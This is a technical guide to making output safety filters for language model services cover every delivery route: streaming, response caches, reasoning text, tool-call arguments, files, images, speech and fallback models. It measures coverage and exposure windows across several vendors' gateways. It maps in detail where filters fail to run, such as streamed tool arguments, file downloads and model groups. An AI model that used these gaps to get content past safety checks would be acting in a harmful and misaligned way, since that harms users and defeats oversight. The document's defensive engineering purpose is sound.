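# Keeping output safety filters consistent across streaming, caching and multimodal delivery in language model services

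## How model output reaches a user, and where the filter sits

A large language model is a program that writes by continuing the text it receives. It sometimes produces content that no customer should see, such as abuse, dangerous instructions or another customer's card number. A company that uses one in a chat assistant, search box or telephone line therefore usually also runs an output filter, which checks the model's output automatically and which vendors often call a guardrail. The filter's decision on one piece of content is a verdict. A policy version is the exact set of rules, thresholds and classifier models in force when the filter gave that verdict.

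The same answer can reach users by several routes. The service may stream it in pieces while the model is still writing, serve it again later from a cache, or convert it to speech. A filter on one of these routes does not automatically cover the others.

A hypothetical shopping assistant sends 100,000 responses a day. It generates and streams 60,000 of them, and generates another 10,000 but sends each one whole. Another 25,000 come from a response cache, which stores finished answers so the assistant can reuse them without running the model. The remaining 5,000 are images or speech. The shop's filter is a classifier that catches 95% of the violations that reach it. One customer asks the assistant whether she can leave a certain heater on overnight.

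### From the question to the screen

The model generates its reply one token at a time, each a piece of text about as long as a short word. It computes each token from the question and the tokens it has already generated. By default, OpenAI's servers generate the entire output and return it in a single HTTP response. If a developer asks for streaming, the servers send the pieces as they are generated, so the user can start reading a long answer before it is finished. In the example in OpenAI's guide, a joke about atoms arrives as "Why", then "don't", then "scientists", each word in its own message. OpenAI warns in the same guide that streaming makes moderation harder, because a fragment is harder to evaluate than a finished text.

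The messages travel as server-sent events, a web standard that lets a server push data to a page over an open connection. The standard, WHATWG's *Server-sent events*, defines a stream as a series of lines in which a blank line ends each event. At the blank line, the browser passes the event to the page's code. If the connection breaks partway through an event, the browser discards the incomplete event, but it has already passed on the earlier ones. An event stream has four fields (event, data, id and retry), none of which can be used to retract an earlier event. Release is the moment when content leaves the service's control and a user can see or hear it. It therefore happens once for an answer sent whole and perhaps hundreds of times for a streamed one.

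Model output often reaches the customer through a gateway, a server between applications and model providers that can cache, route and filter traffic. Vercel runs one that forwards answers as server-sent events, each containing a chunk of the response. OpenAI's *Streaming events*, the reference for these messages, lists fields in a chunk for audio and function calls as well as text. A function call is a structured request to run another program, such as a stock lookup.

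The gateway may also reply without calling the model. If another customer asked about the heater this morning, the response cache already holds an answer. A semantic cache also reuses an answer when the new question is only similar to the old one. *Beyond Query Similarity* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes both from the prefix cache, which stores the model's intermediate computation for the start of a prompt rather than answers. The client, at the end of the path, is the web page, app or loudspeaker that turns the data into something a person sees or hears.

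A filter can sit almost anywhere along this path. Microsoft places one beside the model in its Azure OpenAI service, which runs both the prompt and the completion through an ensemble of classification models. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that operate while a model is in use, lists a similar arrangement at Anthropic, whose server-side classifiers can halt an answer and return a refusal instead. The survey also lists services that run only when the developer calls them, such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint for text and images. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish language models whose filter sits in a proxy. Every request passes through the proxy on its way to the model, and every response passes back through it, either whole or sentence by sentence.

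The gateway sold by TrueFoundry first masks sensitive data in the prompt, then starts the model and checks the prompt while the model runs. Once the answer is complete, one set of filters rewrites it, for instance to remove passwords, and another set checks the rewritten text before the client gets it. Checking after rewriting is sensible because the verdict then applies to the text the customer will read.

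### What a filter does, and how to measure it

The simplest output filter is a word list. A pattern can also catch card numbers that nobody has listed, by matching any sixteen digits in a row. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for assistants that watch a user's screen, combines a list of forbidden fragments with fixed patterns for indirect mentions of the same material. Neither method helps with the heater, because bad advice about it may contain no suspicious words. For that, the shop needs a classifier model, which scores the text as a whole. Llama Guard, a widely used family of such models from Meta, outputs "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token, and *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts it to a local language setting, uses the probability of that token as the score.

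Based on the score, the filter can allow the content, block it, mask the offending part or flag it for human review. TrueFoundry also offers an audit setting that logs violations and lets them through. This is a reasonable way to try out a new filter, but it doesn't increase coverage, which is the share of deliveries on which the filter runs and can enforce its decision.

A filter can miss violations or flag harmless output, and these errors need separate measures. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) defines a guard as a function F(u, w) of a prompt u and an output w that equals 1 for "block" and 0 for "pass". A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output on every prompt, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Neither soundness nor permissiveness is useful alone, since a guard can achieve the first by blocking everything and the second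 by passing everything. In practice, engineers measure degrees of each. Recall is the share of violations that the filter catches, the miss rate is the share it doesn't catch, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) shows how widely a model's miss and false-alarm rates can differ. It tested thirteen models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Among the general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B missed only 8% of the harmful items but flagged 85% of the harmless ones, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% and flagged 10%. Models trained specially for moderation raised fewer false alarms on average, but Llama Guard 3 still missed 34.5% of harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Some of ShieldGemma's misses fall outside its policy, which covers only four types of harm. Most of the items are also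 prompts or statements rather than model answers, so the figures are only a rough guide to how output filters perform. *ExpGuard* (2026) did test answers, in finance, medicine and law. With the threshold set at a 1% false-positive rate, Llama Guard 3 caught 48.1% of the harmful ones, which suggests that the shop's 95% is generous.

A filter's precision, the share of flagged items that really are violations, also has to be recalculated for real traffic, where violations may be rarer than in the test set. Suppose that one in a thousand of the shop's 100,000 daily deliveries contains a violation. The classifier catches 95 of these 100 violations if all of them reach it. If it also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless deliveries, it raises 999 false alarms, and its precision is about 9%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, the same classifier would have a precision of 99%.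 *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports a precision of 0.733 and a recall of 0.688 for its pattern-based filter, and cautions that figures from deliberately difficult cases are not rates for production traffic.

Which error matters more depends on the business. Hu writes the expected cost of a filter as

R = (1 − π) · FA + π · λ · Miss

where π is the share of content that is harmful, FA the false-positive rate, Miss the miss rate and λ the cost of one miss in units of one false alarm. With harmful content at 5% or less and the two errors weighted equally, OLMo-2-7B comes out as the cheapest of the general-purpose models, although it misses more than half of the harm. A shop that regards one piece of fatal heater advice as worse than a single needless refusal will want a much larger λ. False alarms are not free either: the *TWGuard* team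 found in deployment that they annoy users and raise maintenance costs.

### Complete mediation, and the time between check and use

None of these measures shows whether the filter ran at all. An old principle from computer security, complete mediation, applies here. It is one of eight design principles for protection mechanisms in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and it reads: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." This applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal operation. The paper also advises designers to be sceptical of any proposal to save work by remembering the result of an earlier check. If the authority changes, the system must update the remembered result.

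For a language model service, the object is a piece of content and the access is its release. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Saha et al., 2026), which presents a checker for the actions of AI agents, restates Anderson's three criteria for such a component: it runs on every access, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify. A classifier with eight billion parameters fails the last criterion, so the analogy is limited. A service can adopt the older field's requirement that the filter always runs, but not its assurance that the filter is right.

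Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why a missing check tends to stay missing. A mechanism that explicitly grants permission fails by refusing, which people soon notice, whereas one that picks out what to exclude fails by letting things through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. An output filter is nearly always the second kind. If it does not run on spoken answers, users still receive those answers as usual and do not complain.

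Even if a check runs, its result may be out of date by the time the system relies on it. *CWE-367*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes this gap between time of check and time of use, in which a resource changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. In one of MITRE's examples, a program checks that a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name, but by then the name may point to a different file. MITRE's advice includes shortening the interval between check and use and locking the resource before the check. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found the same weakness in language model agents, which may validate a file or a reply from a web service that changes before they act on it. Across 66 test tasks, three countermeasures together reduced the rate of such vulnerabilities in executed runs only from 12% to 8%.

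In output filtering, the content itself may change after the filter checks it. For example, the filter passes three sentences about a heater, and the model then adds a fourth that turns them into bad advice.

A cached answer keeps the same wording when the circumstances change. "Yes, on the lowest setting" may be sound advice about an oil radiator in a living room and dangerous advice about a fan heater in a nursery, yet a semantic cache can rate the two questions as very similar. Pan and colleagues measured this problem on 3,225 pairs of requests, which they built to include changes in details such as authorization, dates and the state of a conversation. GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, returned an unsafe answer in 21.2% of the hits it accepted at a similarity threshold of 0.70, and in 10.4% at 0.90. Ordinary traffic would contain fewer such pairs, and "unsafe" in this experiment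 includes answers that are merely out of date. Still, a stricter threshold reduced the problem without removing it, because similarity between two questions does not show that the same answer is safe for both.

The rules can change too. If the manufacturer recalls the heater at noon and the shop adds a rule about it, the filter produced all of that morning's verdicts under the old policy version.

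Together, these cases show that everything the service releases must be covered by a verdict on that content, in its present context, under the present policy version. The shop can reuse an old verdict instead of running its classifier again on all 100,000 deliveries, as long as the content, context and policy version have not changed. Whoever wants to skip the computation must show that they have not.

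### Inconsistent filters and inaccurate ones

A service can release a violation because its filter ran and erred, in which case the filter is inaccurate. It can also release one because the filter did not run on that route, in which case the filter is inconsistent. A verdict that has lapsed belongs under inconsistency as well, since nothing valid covers the delivery. The difference matters because the repairs have nothing in common. Here is the shop's day again, with the supposed one violation per thousand deliveries spread evenly:

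| Route | Deliveries a day | Violations | Caught if the filter runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated afresh, streamed | 60,000 | 60 | 57 |
| Generated afresh, sent whole | 10,000 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Response cache | 25,000 | 25 | 23.75 |
| Images or speech | 5,000 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100 | 95 |

If the filter skips streamed answers, as TrueFoundry's documentation says its gateway's output guardrails do, the shop catches 38 violations a day and releases 62. Buying a classifier with 99% recall would raise the number caught to between 39 and 40, while running the existing classifier on streamed answers too would raise it to 95.

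In general, the share of violations caught is the sum, over all routes k, of s(k) · c(k) · r(k), where s(k) is the share of violations that occur on route k, c(k) is the coverage there and r(k) is the recall there. If c(k) is zero, improving r(k) makes no difference. The table spreads violations evenly across routes for simplicity, which probably overstates the share caught, since people who want forbidden output have every reason to look for the route without a filter. Recall will also vary between routes. A classifier with a recall of 95% on finished text may do worse on half a sentence, and it cannot read a picture at all. Benchmark scores don't account for any of this, because every benchmark item goes directly to the filter.

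## List every route and what is checked on it

To work out what the filters cover, an engineer needs a complete list of routes. The four in the shop's table are too broad. A streamed answer about the heater may include the visible reply, the model's reasoning in a panel above it and a function call that looks up the stock. A filter can check only one of these, so each needs its own row.

### How to build the inventory

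The easiest way to list the routes is to start at the client and work backwards. The engineer writes down everything a customer can see, hear or download, then traces each item to the server that released it and to the model or store it came from. Checking the gateway's configuration will probably turn up endpoints and models that nobody remembered. Two deliveries need separate rows if they differ in endpoint, in whether the service streams them, in the field that holds the text or in the model name the application requests, because any of these can determine whether a filter runs.

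For every row, the engineer answers four questions:

1. Does the filter run on this route under the current settings?
2. What text does it receive?
3. Can its verdict stop the release?
4. What does the log record, including when the filter does not run?

Each answer should have a source and a date or software version, because products change. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry, but the shop should count that route as uncovered until a test shows otherwise.

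Product documentation can fill in many of the cells. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, as of August 2026, describes the AI Gateway filter, which uses the Llama Guard 3 classifier. *Guardrail Behavior* covers the AISIX gateway, and agentgateway's *About guardrails* covers a gateway that operators can configure through Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers. The AISIX and agentgateway documentation is undated, so a team that uses either gateway should note which version it runs.

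| Route | Gateway | Does the filter run? | What it sees | Can it block? | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | Cloudflare | Yes | Response text | Yes | Type of hazard |
| Streamed text, REST API | Cloudflare | Yes | Response text | No | The verdict |
| Streamed text, gateway endpoints | Cloudflare | Yes | The full response | Yes, but the answer no longer streams | Type of hazard |
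| Streamed text, default setting | agentgateway | No | Nothing | No | No response check |
| Streamed text, streaming checks on | agentgateway | Yes | Portions of about 1,024 bytes | Yes, but it cannot mask | Results, except for masks it fails to apply |
| Cached answer | Any | Depends on whether the cache comes before the filter | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reasoning text | AISIX | No | Nothing | No | Only the check on the visible answer |
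| Reasoning text, sent whole | agentgateway | Yes | Reasoning in plain text | Yes | Result of the check |
| Tool-call arguments | agentgateway | Not by default | Nothing, unless the operator adds them | Only in answers sent whole | Result, if added |
| Structured event of an unfamiliar type, streamed | AISIX | Yes | Nothing from that event | No | Unknown |
| File download | AISIX | No | Nothing | No | An empty field |
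| Batch job | AISIX | Yes | The job's request and response bodies | Yes | The verdict, but not any bytes it failed to decode |
| Generated image | Cloudflare | Yes | The image's web address | Only because of the address | Type of hazard |
| Speech made from text | AISIX | On the request only | The words to be spoken | Yes, before the speech exists | Result of the request check |
| Live audio | AISIX | No | Nothing | No | Unknown |
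| Fallback model in a group | AISIX | Not if attached only to that model | Nothing | No | Unknown |

### Streamed text

Cloudflare applies the same filter to streamed answers on both of its interfaces, but the verdict takes effect on only one. On the REST API, the gateway evaluates the answer and logs the result, but the customer receives the full stream regardless. On the gateway endpoints, it buffers the answer, evaluates it and sends it in one piece. A dashboard that only counted verdicts might show no difference between the two. If the shop used the REST API and had no filter on cached answers, images or speech, only its 10,000 whole answers would count as covered, or 10% of deliveries. Moving to the gateway endpoints would raise coverage to 70%, but answers would no longer stream.

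agentgateway does not check streamed answers unless the operator turns this on, and the main cost of doing so is delay. With the setting on, the gateway collects 1,024 bytes of response text, checks them, sends them and starts again. That is roughly 170 words of English, so a short answer about the heater would arrive all at once. Operators cannot change the threshold. Each check also takes time: less than a millisecond for a pattern and 50 to 200 milliseconds for an outside moderation service, by agentgateway's estimate. Cloudflare gives about 500 milliseconds per request for its own classifier.

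A pattern filter in agentgateway masks by default, and masking does not work on streams. If the shop adds a pattern for card numbers and keeps the default action, a streamed card number passes through unchanged even with the setting on. The customer gets no error and the gateway logs no event. To stop the number, the shop has to change the action to "reject".

According to its documentation, agentgateway cannot rewrite content already on its way to the client. This is only partly convincing, since the gateway holds back each portion while checking it. AISIX also holds streams back, and it masks them, so the limit seems to come from agentgateway's design rather than from streaming itself.

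### Reasoning text

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If the shop's page shows these steps to the customer, or saves them where she can open them, they are a route like any other.

AISIX neither scans nor masks the model's reasoning, whether the answer is streamed or whole, while agentgateway passes plain-text reasoning to its response filters by default. Earlier versions of AISIX did scan reasoning on three paths, more or less by accident. After the upgrade that ended this, a forbidden term that appeared only in the reasoning no longer caused a block, although the operator had changed nothing else. An inventory therefore needs to be rechecked after every upgrade.

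Anthropic attaches a cryptographic signature to the reasoning blocks its models produce. Changing a single word invalidates the signature, so a gateway cannot mask anything inside a signed block. Blocking leaves the text unchanged, so the signature does not explain a failure to block. AISIX itself applies blocking rules to signed reasoning when an application sends it back to the model in a later request. agentgateway also scans signed content in responses, and rejects the response if a mask would alter that content. This is safer for a shop that displays reasoning. A shop whose gateway cannot do this could stop displaying reasoning.

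Other reasoning arrives encrypted, and neither gateway can read it. The customer can't read it either, so this matters less for output filtering than for a business worried about what data it sends to a provider.

### Tool calls and structured fields

When a model calls a tool, it writes the arguments, and customers may see some of them. Suppose the shop's assistant can send confirmation emails. The model puts the text of the email in the arguments of a function call, so a filter that checks only chat messages misses it.

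By default, agentgateway does not scan tool call arguments. An operator can add them through the `scope` setting, but the new value replaces the default list, so entering only "ToolInput" turns off the check on ordinary messages. For streamed responses, `scope` accepts only messages, so agentgateway never scans streamed arguments.

Masking is also risky here. Arguments usually travel as JSON, a text format that uses punctuation to separate labelled fields, and some interfaces treat the whole argument string as one piece of text. If a pattern matches across the punctuation, masking the match can leave text that the receiving program cannot parse, a problem that blocking avoids.

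The shop can also check arguments later, when they reach the tool. AISIX scans the arguments and results of calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. However, a filter attached to a model does not cover these calls, because an MCP call does not name a model. The operator has to attach the filter to the tool server as well, or to the whole environment.

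The filter also needs a rule for extracting text from structured answers. For example, an assistant might return its heater advice as a JSON object with separate fields for a title, the advice and a warning. If the rule lists specific fields, the filter will miss any field that a developer adds later.

AISIX handles content it does not recognise in three ways, depending on the endpoint. On its Responses and Messages endpoints, which follow formats from OpenAI and Anthropic, if a streamed event has an unfamiliar type but is valid JSON, it relays the event without scanning it. On its chat completions endpoint, it rebuilds every chunk from what it has decoded, so content it cannot decode is dropped. On passthrough routes, which forward a provider's own format, it scans the entire body as text if it cannot find a recognised text field.

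*Guardrail Behavior* defends relaying unfamiliar events by arguing that rejecting them would cut off correct responses that customers receive today. This makes sense for a general-purpose gateway, whose maker cannot know every event type a provider will introduce. A shop that defines its own fields can be stricter and have its server forward only the fields on a fixed list. The filter can use the same list to determine which fields to check.

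### Files, images and speech

AISIX runs no filters on file uploads or downloads, regardless of which filters the operator attaches. Text that the gateway would block in a chat message passes through in a file.

This also weakens the entry for batch jobs, in which an application submits many requests at once and collects the answers later. AISIX scans the bodies of the requests and responses that manage the job. But in OpenAI's batch format, the answers come back in a file that the application downloads. With a provider that follows this format, the filter would scan the job's description but not its results. A shop that generates product descriptions in overnight batches should filter the downloaded file before publishing any of them.

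Speech has two rows in the table because it can be produced in two ways. If the shop generates text and then requests a spoken version, the request contains the words the customer will hear, so AISIX's check on the request covers them. In a live spoken conversation, the gateway scans the text frames but relays the binary ones, which can carry the sound, without a check. For images, AISIX checks only the request, while Cloudflare doesn't retrieve the finished image and reads only its address, which rarely reveals what the picture shows.

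Some of these exclusions exist because a filter cannot read the format. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes how LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, works with Amazon's filter of the same name. The filter cannot scan PDFs, audio, video, images supplied as web addresses, and some other attachments. LiteLLM refuses a request that contains one unless the operator tells it to skip the check. An operator that uses Bedrock through a gateway should mark reasoning and tool-call blocks "unknown" until it has tested them on its own installation, because the gateway determines which text reaches Amazon.

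Cloudflare also skips the responses of embedding models and of any model type it does not recognise. This is harmless for embeddings, which are lists of numbers, but more worrying for unrecognised types, because a model the shop has just adopted could well be one of them.

### Fallback models

A gateway often groups several models under one name so that it can switch to another when the usual one is slow or unavailable. In AISIX, a filter attached to a model runs only when the application requests that model by name. If the shop attaches its filter to model m and then places m in group g, the filter runs on requests to m but not on requests to g, even when the gateway passes them on to m.

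Adding a model can reduce coverage too. An operator may attach a filter to a wildcard such as "openai/*", which covers every model from that provider. If a colleague later adds one of those models under its exact name, that name takes precedence and the wildcard's filter no longer applies to the model. Attaching the filter to the whole environment avoids both problems, but it also filters internal uses that may not need it.

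### What the gaps cost

Suppose the shop's inventory shows that its filter covers only fresh text, both streamed and whole. That is 70,000 of 100,000 deliveries, or 70%. If violations are spread evenly, the service catches 0.70 × 95% = 66.5% of them. It releases 33.5 of the day's 100 violations, including 3.5 that the classifier missed and 30 that it never checked.

In practice, violations will probably concentrate on the unchecked routes, and nobody at the shop sees flagged examples from those routes that might prompt a repair. Let c be the coverage, r the filter's recall, and m the number of times more common violations are on unchecked routes than on checked ones. Then

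share caught = r · c / (c + m · (1 − c))

With m = 1, this gives the 66.5% above. If violations are five times as common on the unchecked routes as on the checked ones, the share caught falls to about 30%, and if they are ten times as common, it falls to 18%. In all three cases, coverage is 70% and the classifier catches 95% of the violations in the output it checks.

If violations are ten times as common on unchecked routes as on checked ones (m = 10), a better classifier with 99% recall would catch just under 19% of all violations. Extending the existing classifier to the 25,000 cached answers would raise the share caught to about 62%, even if violations remained ten times as common in images and speech, the only outputs still unchecked.

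The result also depends on what the shop counts as covered. If 20,000 of its 70,000 fresh answers display reasoning that the filter does not read, the filter runs on all 70,000 but reads everything the customer sees in only 50,000. The stricter figure is better because a customer can find a violation in the reasoning as easily as in the reply.

### When the software does not do what the documentation promises

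An inventory built from documentation describes how the software is meant to work. Two defects that contributors found in LiteLLM in 2026 show how much actual behavior can differ.

LiteLLM lets an operator attach a filter to a single model. The release notes for this feature, *v1.74.9-stable*, give the example of a business that runs one model on its own machines, rents another, and wants to keep personal data away from the rented one. In pull request 23774 (a proposed code change), *fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call*, michelligabriele (2026) reported that such filters were not running on answers sent whole rather than streamed.

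LiteLLM runs one of these filters only if its name appears in the request's metadata, and a helper function copies the name there from the model's settings. The code for streamed answers called this function, but the code for whole answers did not, so LiteLLM skipped the filter on whole answers without raising an error.

The filter ran on streamed answers but skipped whole ones unless the request named it, although streaming is where filters are usually expected to go missing. An engineer who named the filter in a test request would therefore have concluded that everything worked. LiteLLM's *v1.83.3-stable* lists the five-line fix among its changes. An earlier fix for the same complaint had repaired only the check that runs before the model is called.

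The other defect is harder to spot. Amazon's filter can apply different rules to input and output, for example by blocking people's names only in what the model writes. In pull request 26144, *fix(bedrock_guardrails): use Bedrock OUTPUT source for apply_guardrail when scanning model responses*, shivamrawat1 (2026) found that LiteLLM labelled streamed answers correctly but labelled whole answers as input when it sent them to Amazon. Amazon therefore applied the input rules and let the names through.

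This route would have passed all four questions in the shop's inventory, because the filter ran, received the right text, could block it and left a record, but it applied the wrong rules. An automated reviewer pointed out that LiteLLM's existing test of this function with a model response contained no text, so it never reached the call to Amazon. The contributor added two tests that check the label. A third-party copy of the release notes, headed *Verify Docker Image Signature*, lists the fix among the changes between nightly builds 1.83.10 and 1.83.11.

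A related fault affected input filters on LiteLLM's Responses endpoint. The text filters had been scanning an empty payload, which a filter will nearly always pass, instead of the user's text and tool output. LiteLLM's *v1.91.3* restored them.

### Compare the logs with the deliveries

The gateway's own log may not show any of this. When a file passes through AISIX, the log fields for filter evidence stay empty, even when a strict filter is attached. A filter with no attachment never runs, and AISIX treats this as a valid state. An operator can cause it unintentionally by deleting the only model a filter was attached to, which also removes the attachment. The gateway logs one warning that names the filter.

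The shop can look for missing checks by comparing two counts for each route. The last server before the client, which sits outside the filter, counts everything it releases. Theाsecond count covers only the verdicts that could have stopped a release. In the example, the totals are 100,000 and 70,000, and the difference of 30,000 should match the 25,000 cached answers and 5,000 images and speech clips that the inventory lists as uncovered. A larger difference means that a route is missing from the list or that a filter has stopped running, as LiteLLM's did on whole answers.

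Logging how many characters the filter read also helps, because it would expose an empty payload on the first day. Neither count would have caught the mislabelled output, because every answer had a verdict and the filter had read text for every verdict. To find that kind of fault, the shop has to test each route with a harmless phrase that its output rules forbid and see whether the phrase gets through.

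## Decide when streamed text may be released

When a service filters streamed text, the engineer has to decide whether users wait for the filter's result. With hold-back, the service buffers generated text until the filter has checked it. With asynchronous filtering, the service releases text immediately while the filter checks it, and stops the stream if the filter finds a violation. The exposure window is the amount of content a user can receive between the violation and the stop.

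Suppose the shop's model writes 200 characters a second and its classifier takes 0.3 seconds per check. A customer asks for a comparison of six heaters, and the answer runs to 5,000 characters, or 25 seconds of writing. The shop has four ways to release it:

| Release mode | First text appears after | Checks | Exposure after a violation | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 25.3 seconds | 1 | None | Short replies, emails, tool-call arguments |
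| Hold back in 200-character chunks | 1.3 seconds | 25 | None, if the filter recognises the violation in text it still holds | Customer chat, regulated businesses |
| Filter asynchronously, 200-character chunks | Almost at once | 25 | Up to 260 characters | Internal tools, creative writing |
| Hold the first 1,024 bytes, then scan every 500 characters | 5.1 seconds | 9 | About 500 characters, for violations that a pattern can catch | Long answers whose faults show early |

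### Holding the answer, whole or in chunks

Holding the whole answer is the simplest choice. The filter checks the finished text once, with full context, and can still block or mask any of it. OpenAI Guardrails, a library for adding filters to applications, works this way by default, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends it where compliance is critical. Holding the heater comparison would leave the customer with a blank screen for 25 seconds. A 200-character reply would take 1.3 seconds, which few customers would mind. The confirmation emails that the shop's assistant writes should always be held until they are checked, since customers don't see them until they are finished anyway.

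The usual compromise is to hold and check the answer in chunks. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, Azure OpenAI by default fills a buffer, runs the filter on it, and releases the text or returns an error in its place, repeating this until the stream ends. Amazon's Bedrock has a similar default, which AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls synchronous mode.

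The first chunk of the shop's answer takes one second to write and 0.3 seconds to check. The model keeps writing during the check, so later chunks arrive at one per second and the whole answer finishes only 0.3 seconds later than it would without a filter.

In synchronous mode, the classifier's verdicts arrive before the text is released. AWS credits this mode with "better accuracy", but the classifier is no better at recognising violations. Later text can still turn a harmless chunk into a violation, so holding back chunks prevents exposure only when the filter can recognise the violation in text it has not yet released.

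### How far a violation runs under asynchronous filtering

Let c be the chunk size in characters, r the generation rate in characters per second and d the time one check takes. In the worst case, the violation is complete just as a new chunk begins. The filter cannot start its check until the chunk is full, and by then the service has released c more characters. The check takes another d seconds, during which the service releases r · d more. The exposure window is therefore at most

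E = c + r · d

With the shop's figures, E = 200 + 200 × 0.3 = 260 characters, or about 45 words. If violations are equally likely to end anywhere in a chunk, the average is 160 characters.

At 200 characters a second, 260 characters take 1.3 seconds. This equals the delay before the first chunk under hold-back, because both are the time needed to fill one chunk and check it. Hold-back makes every customer wait that long at the start, while asynchronous filtering lets a violation continue for that long. Smaller chunks or a faster classifier shorten both periods.

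E counts only the text that follows the violation, because the violation itself is already on the screen. If the model prints another customer's card number, the harm is complete with the last digit, so stopping the stream achieves very little. Stopping is more useful when harm builds up over a long passage. If an answer contains 3,000 characters of dangerous instructions and the filter can recognise them after the first 300, the customer receives at most 560 characters, less than a fifth of the passage.

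The formula also assumes that the filter keeps up with the model. With 50-character chunks, a new chunk is ready every 0.25 seconds, but each check still takes 0.3. If the filter runs one check at a time, it falls another 0.05 seconds behind with each chunk. By the fiftieth chunk, a violation can run for 600 characters, although the formula gives 110. To keep up, such a filter needs chunks of at least r · d characters, here 60, so its exposure window is at least 120 characters. Running checks in parallel removes this limit but does not reduce the number of checks.

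Faster models make the second term more important. At 1,000 characters a second, the shop's 200-character chunks would expose up to 500 characters even with parallel checks.

### Reading the signals from Azure

In *Content streaming*, the newer of its two guides, Microsoft guarantees that its asynchronous filter will send a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violating content. It doesn't give a chunk size or check time for this filter. At the shop's rate, 1,000 characters is about 170 words and takes five seconds to stream. A reply about one heater will often be shorter than that, so the customer can receive all of it before the signal is due.

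While the text streams, Azure sends separate messages with the filter's results and three positions:

- `start_offset` and `end_offset` mark the stretch of text that a result applies to.
- `check_offset` marks how far the service has fully checked the text, and it never decreases.

An application can use these to work out which part of the text on screen has a verdict. Microsoft illustrates them with two sample streams, which also show some ways to misread them.

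In one sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The first result covers positions 65 to 1,056 and rates the text safe for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A second message covers the same 991 characters, reports protected material and ends the stream. The service had already sent all of that text, so this example used nearly the whole window. An application that released the text after the first "safe" result would have released text later flagged as protected, because another detector had not yet finished.

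In the other sample, a user asks "What is color?" and the answer passes. The message that marks the end of the model's text arrives before the last filter result, so an application that closes the connection when the text ends would miss that result. The positions in the filter results count from the beginning of the prompt, but the question is 14 characters long and the first result starts at 44. The count apparently includes text that the user did not type, so measuring the question is not a reliable way to find where the answer begins.

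Microsoft at first limited asynchronous filtering to a preview for approved customers, and now offers it to everyone. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over the model's output, but this protection may not cover content that asynchronous filtering flags only after release.

### Where products put the switch

In Azure, an operator sets the release mode in a filter configuration attached to a deployment, so it applies to every application that uses the deployment. In Bedrock, a developer sets the mode in each request with a field called `streamProcessingMode`, which takes the value "ASYNCHRONOUS" in one interface and, according to AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* (2026), "async" in another. Two of the shop's applications could therefore use the same Bedrock filter but have different exposure windows. An inventory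 of routes needs to record the mode for each calling application, not just for each filter.

Bedrock's asynchronous mode also does not support masking of sensitive information, because it sends the text before a mask can be applied. A service that relies on masking card numbers has to use synchronous mode for those answers.

In OpenAI Guardrails, setting the ordinary `stream` parameter to true makes text appear sooner, but it also runs the output checks during release instead of before it. OpenAI warns that violating content "may briefly appear" but doesn't say how much. The guide includes no option between holding the whole answer and releasing text immediately, so a developer who wants to hold back and check text in chunks would have to build that.

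NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for the same purpose, has a setting called `stream_first`, which is on by default. NVIDIA's documentation and blog describe its effect differently. According to the documentation page *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the toolkit waits for a full chunk of 200 tokens, releases it, then checks it and continues only if it passes. According to the blog post *Stream Smarter and Safer*, the toolkit releases each token as the model generates it while filling the filter's buffer.

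Whether the setting is worth using depends on which source is right. Two hundred tokens are roughly 800 characters, which the shop's model writes in four seconds. If the documentation is right, the customer waits those four seconds anyway, and turning `stream_first` off would add only 0.3 seconds while keeping up to 800 characters of unchecked text off her screen. If the blog post is right, turning it off delays the first word by 4.3 seconds, which is a significant drawback. A developer can find out which is right by timing the first token on the installed version.

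NeMo's streaming function rightly returns an error if an operator sets up output filters but forgets to enable them for streaming. Agentgateway sends the text out unchecked when an operator makes the same mistake.

### The case for asynchronous filtering

NVIDIA argues that people judge a service's speed by the time to the first token, and that streaming removes the "dead air" before an answer. It recommends streaming with filters even for customer support, but it gives no measurements of the gain, only ratings of "high" and "low". Microsoft is more cautious and suggests chunked hold-back for chatbots in regulated industries. It suggests the asynchronous filter for internal development tools and writing assistants, provided that the application can remove text it has already shown.

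Holding back the first chunk of each of the shop's 60,000 daily streamed answers makes customers wait a combined 78,000 seconds a day, or nearly 22 hours. This lets the filter stop 57 violations before anyone sees them, at about 23 minutes of waiting per violation, though asynchronous filtering would have cut off most of the long ones anyway. Twenty-three minutes may be too much to prevent a rude remark, but it seems justified to prevent advice that could start a fire, especially as no single customer waits more than 1.3 seconds.

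Briefly exposing text is also easier to defend on a web page the shop controls, because people read much more slowly than models write. At about four words a second, a customer needs around eleven seconds to read the 260 exposed characters, and she is probably still several paragraphs behind when they arrive. If the page removes them promptly, she may never read them. This argument does not apply when another program receives the stream and acts on it, or when a loudspeaker reads the text aloud.

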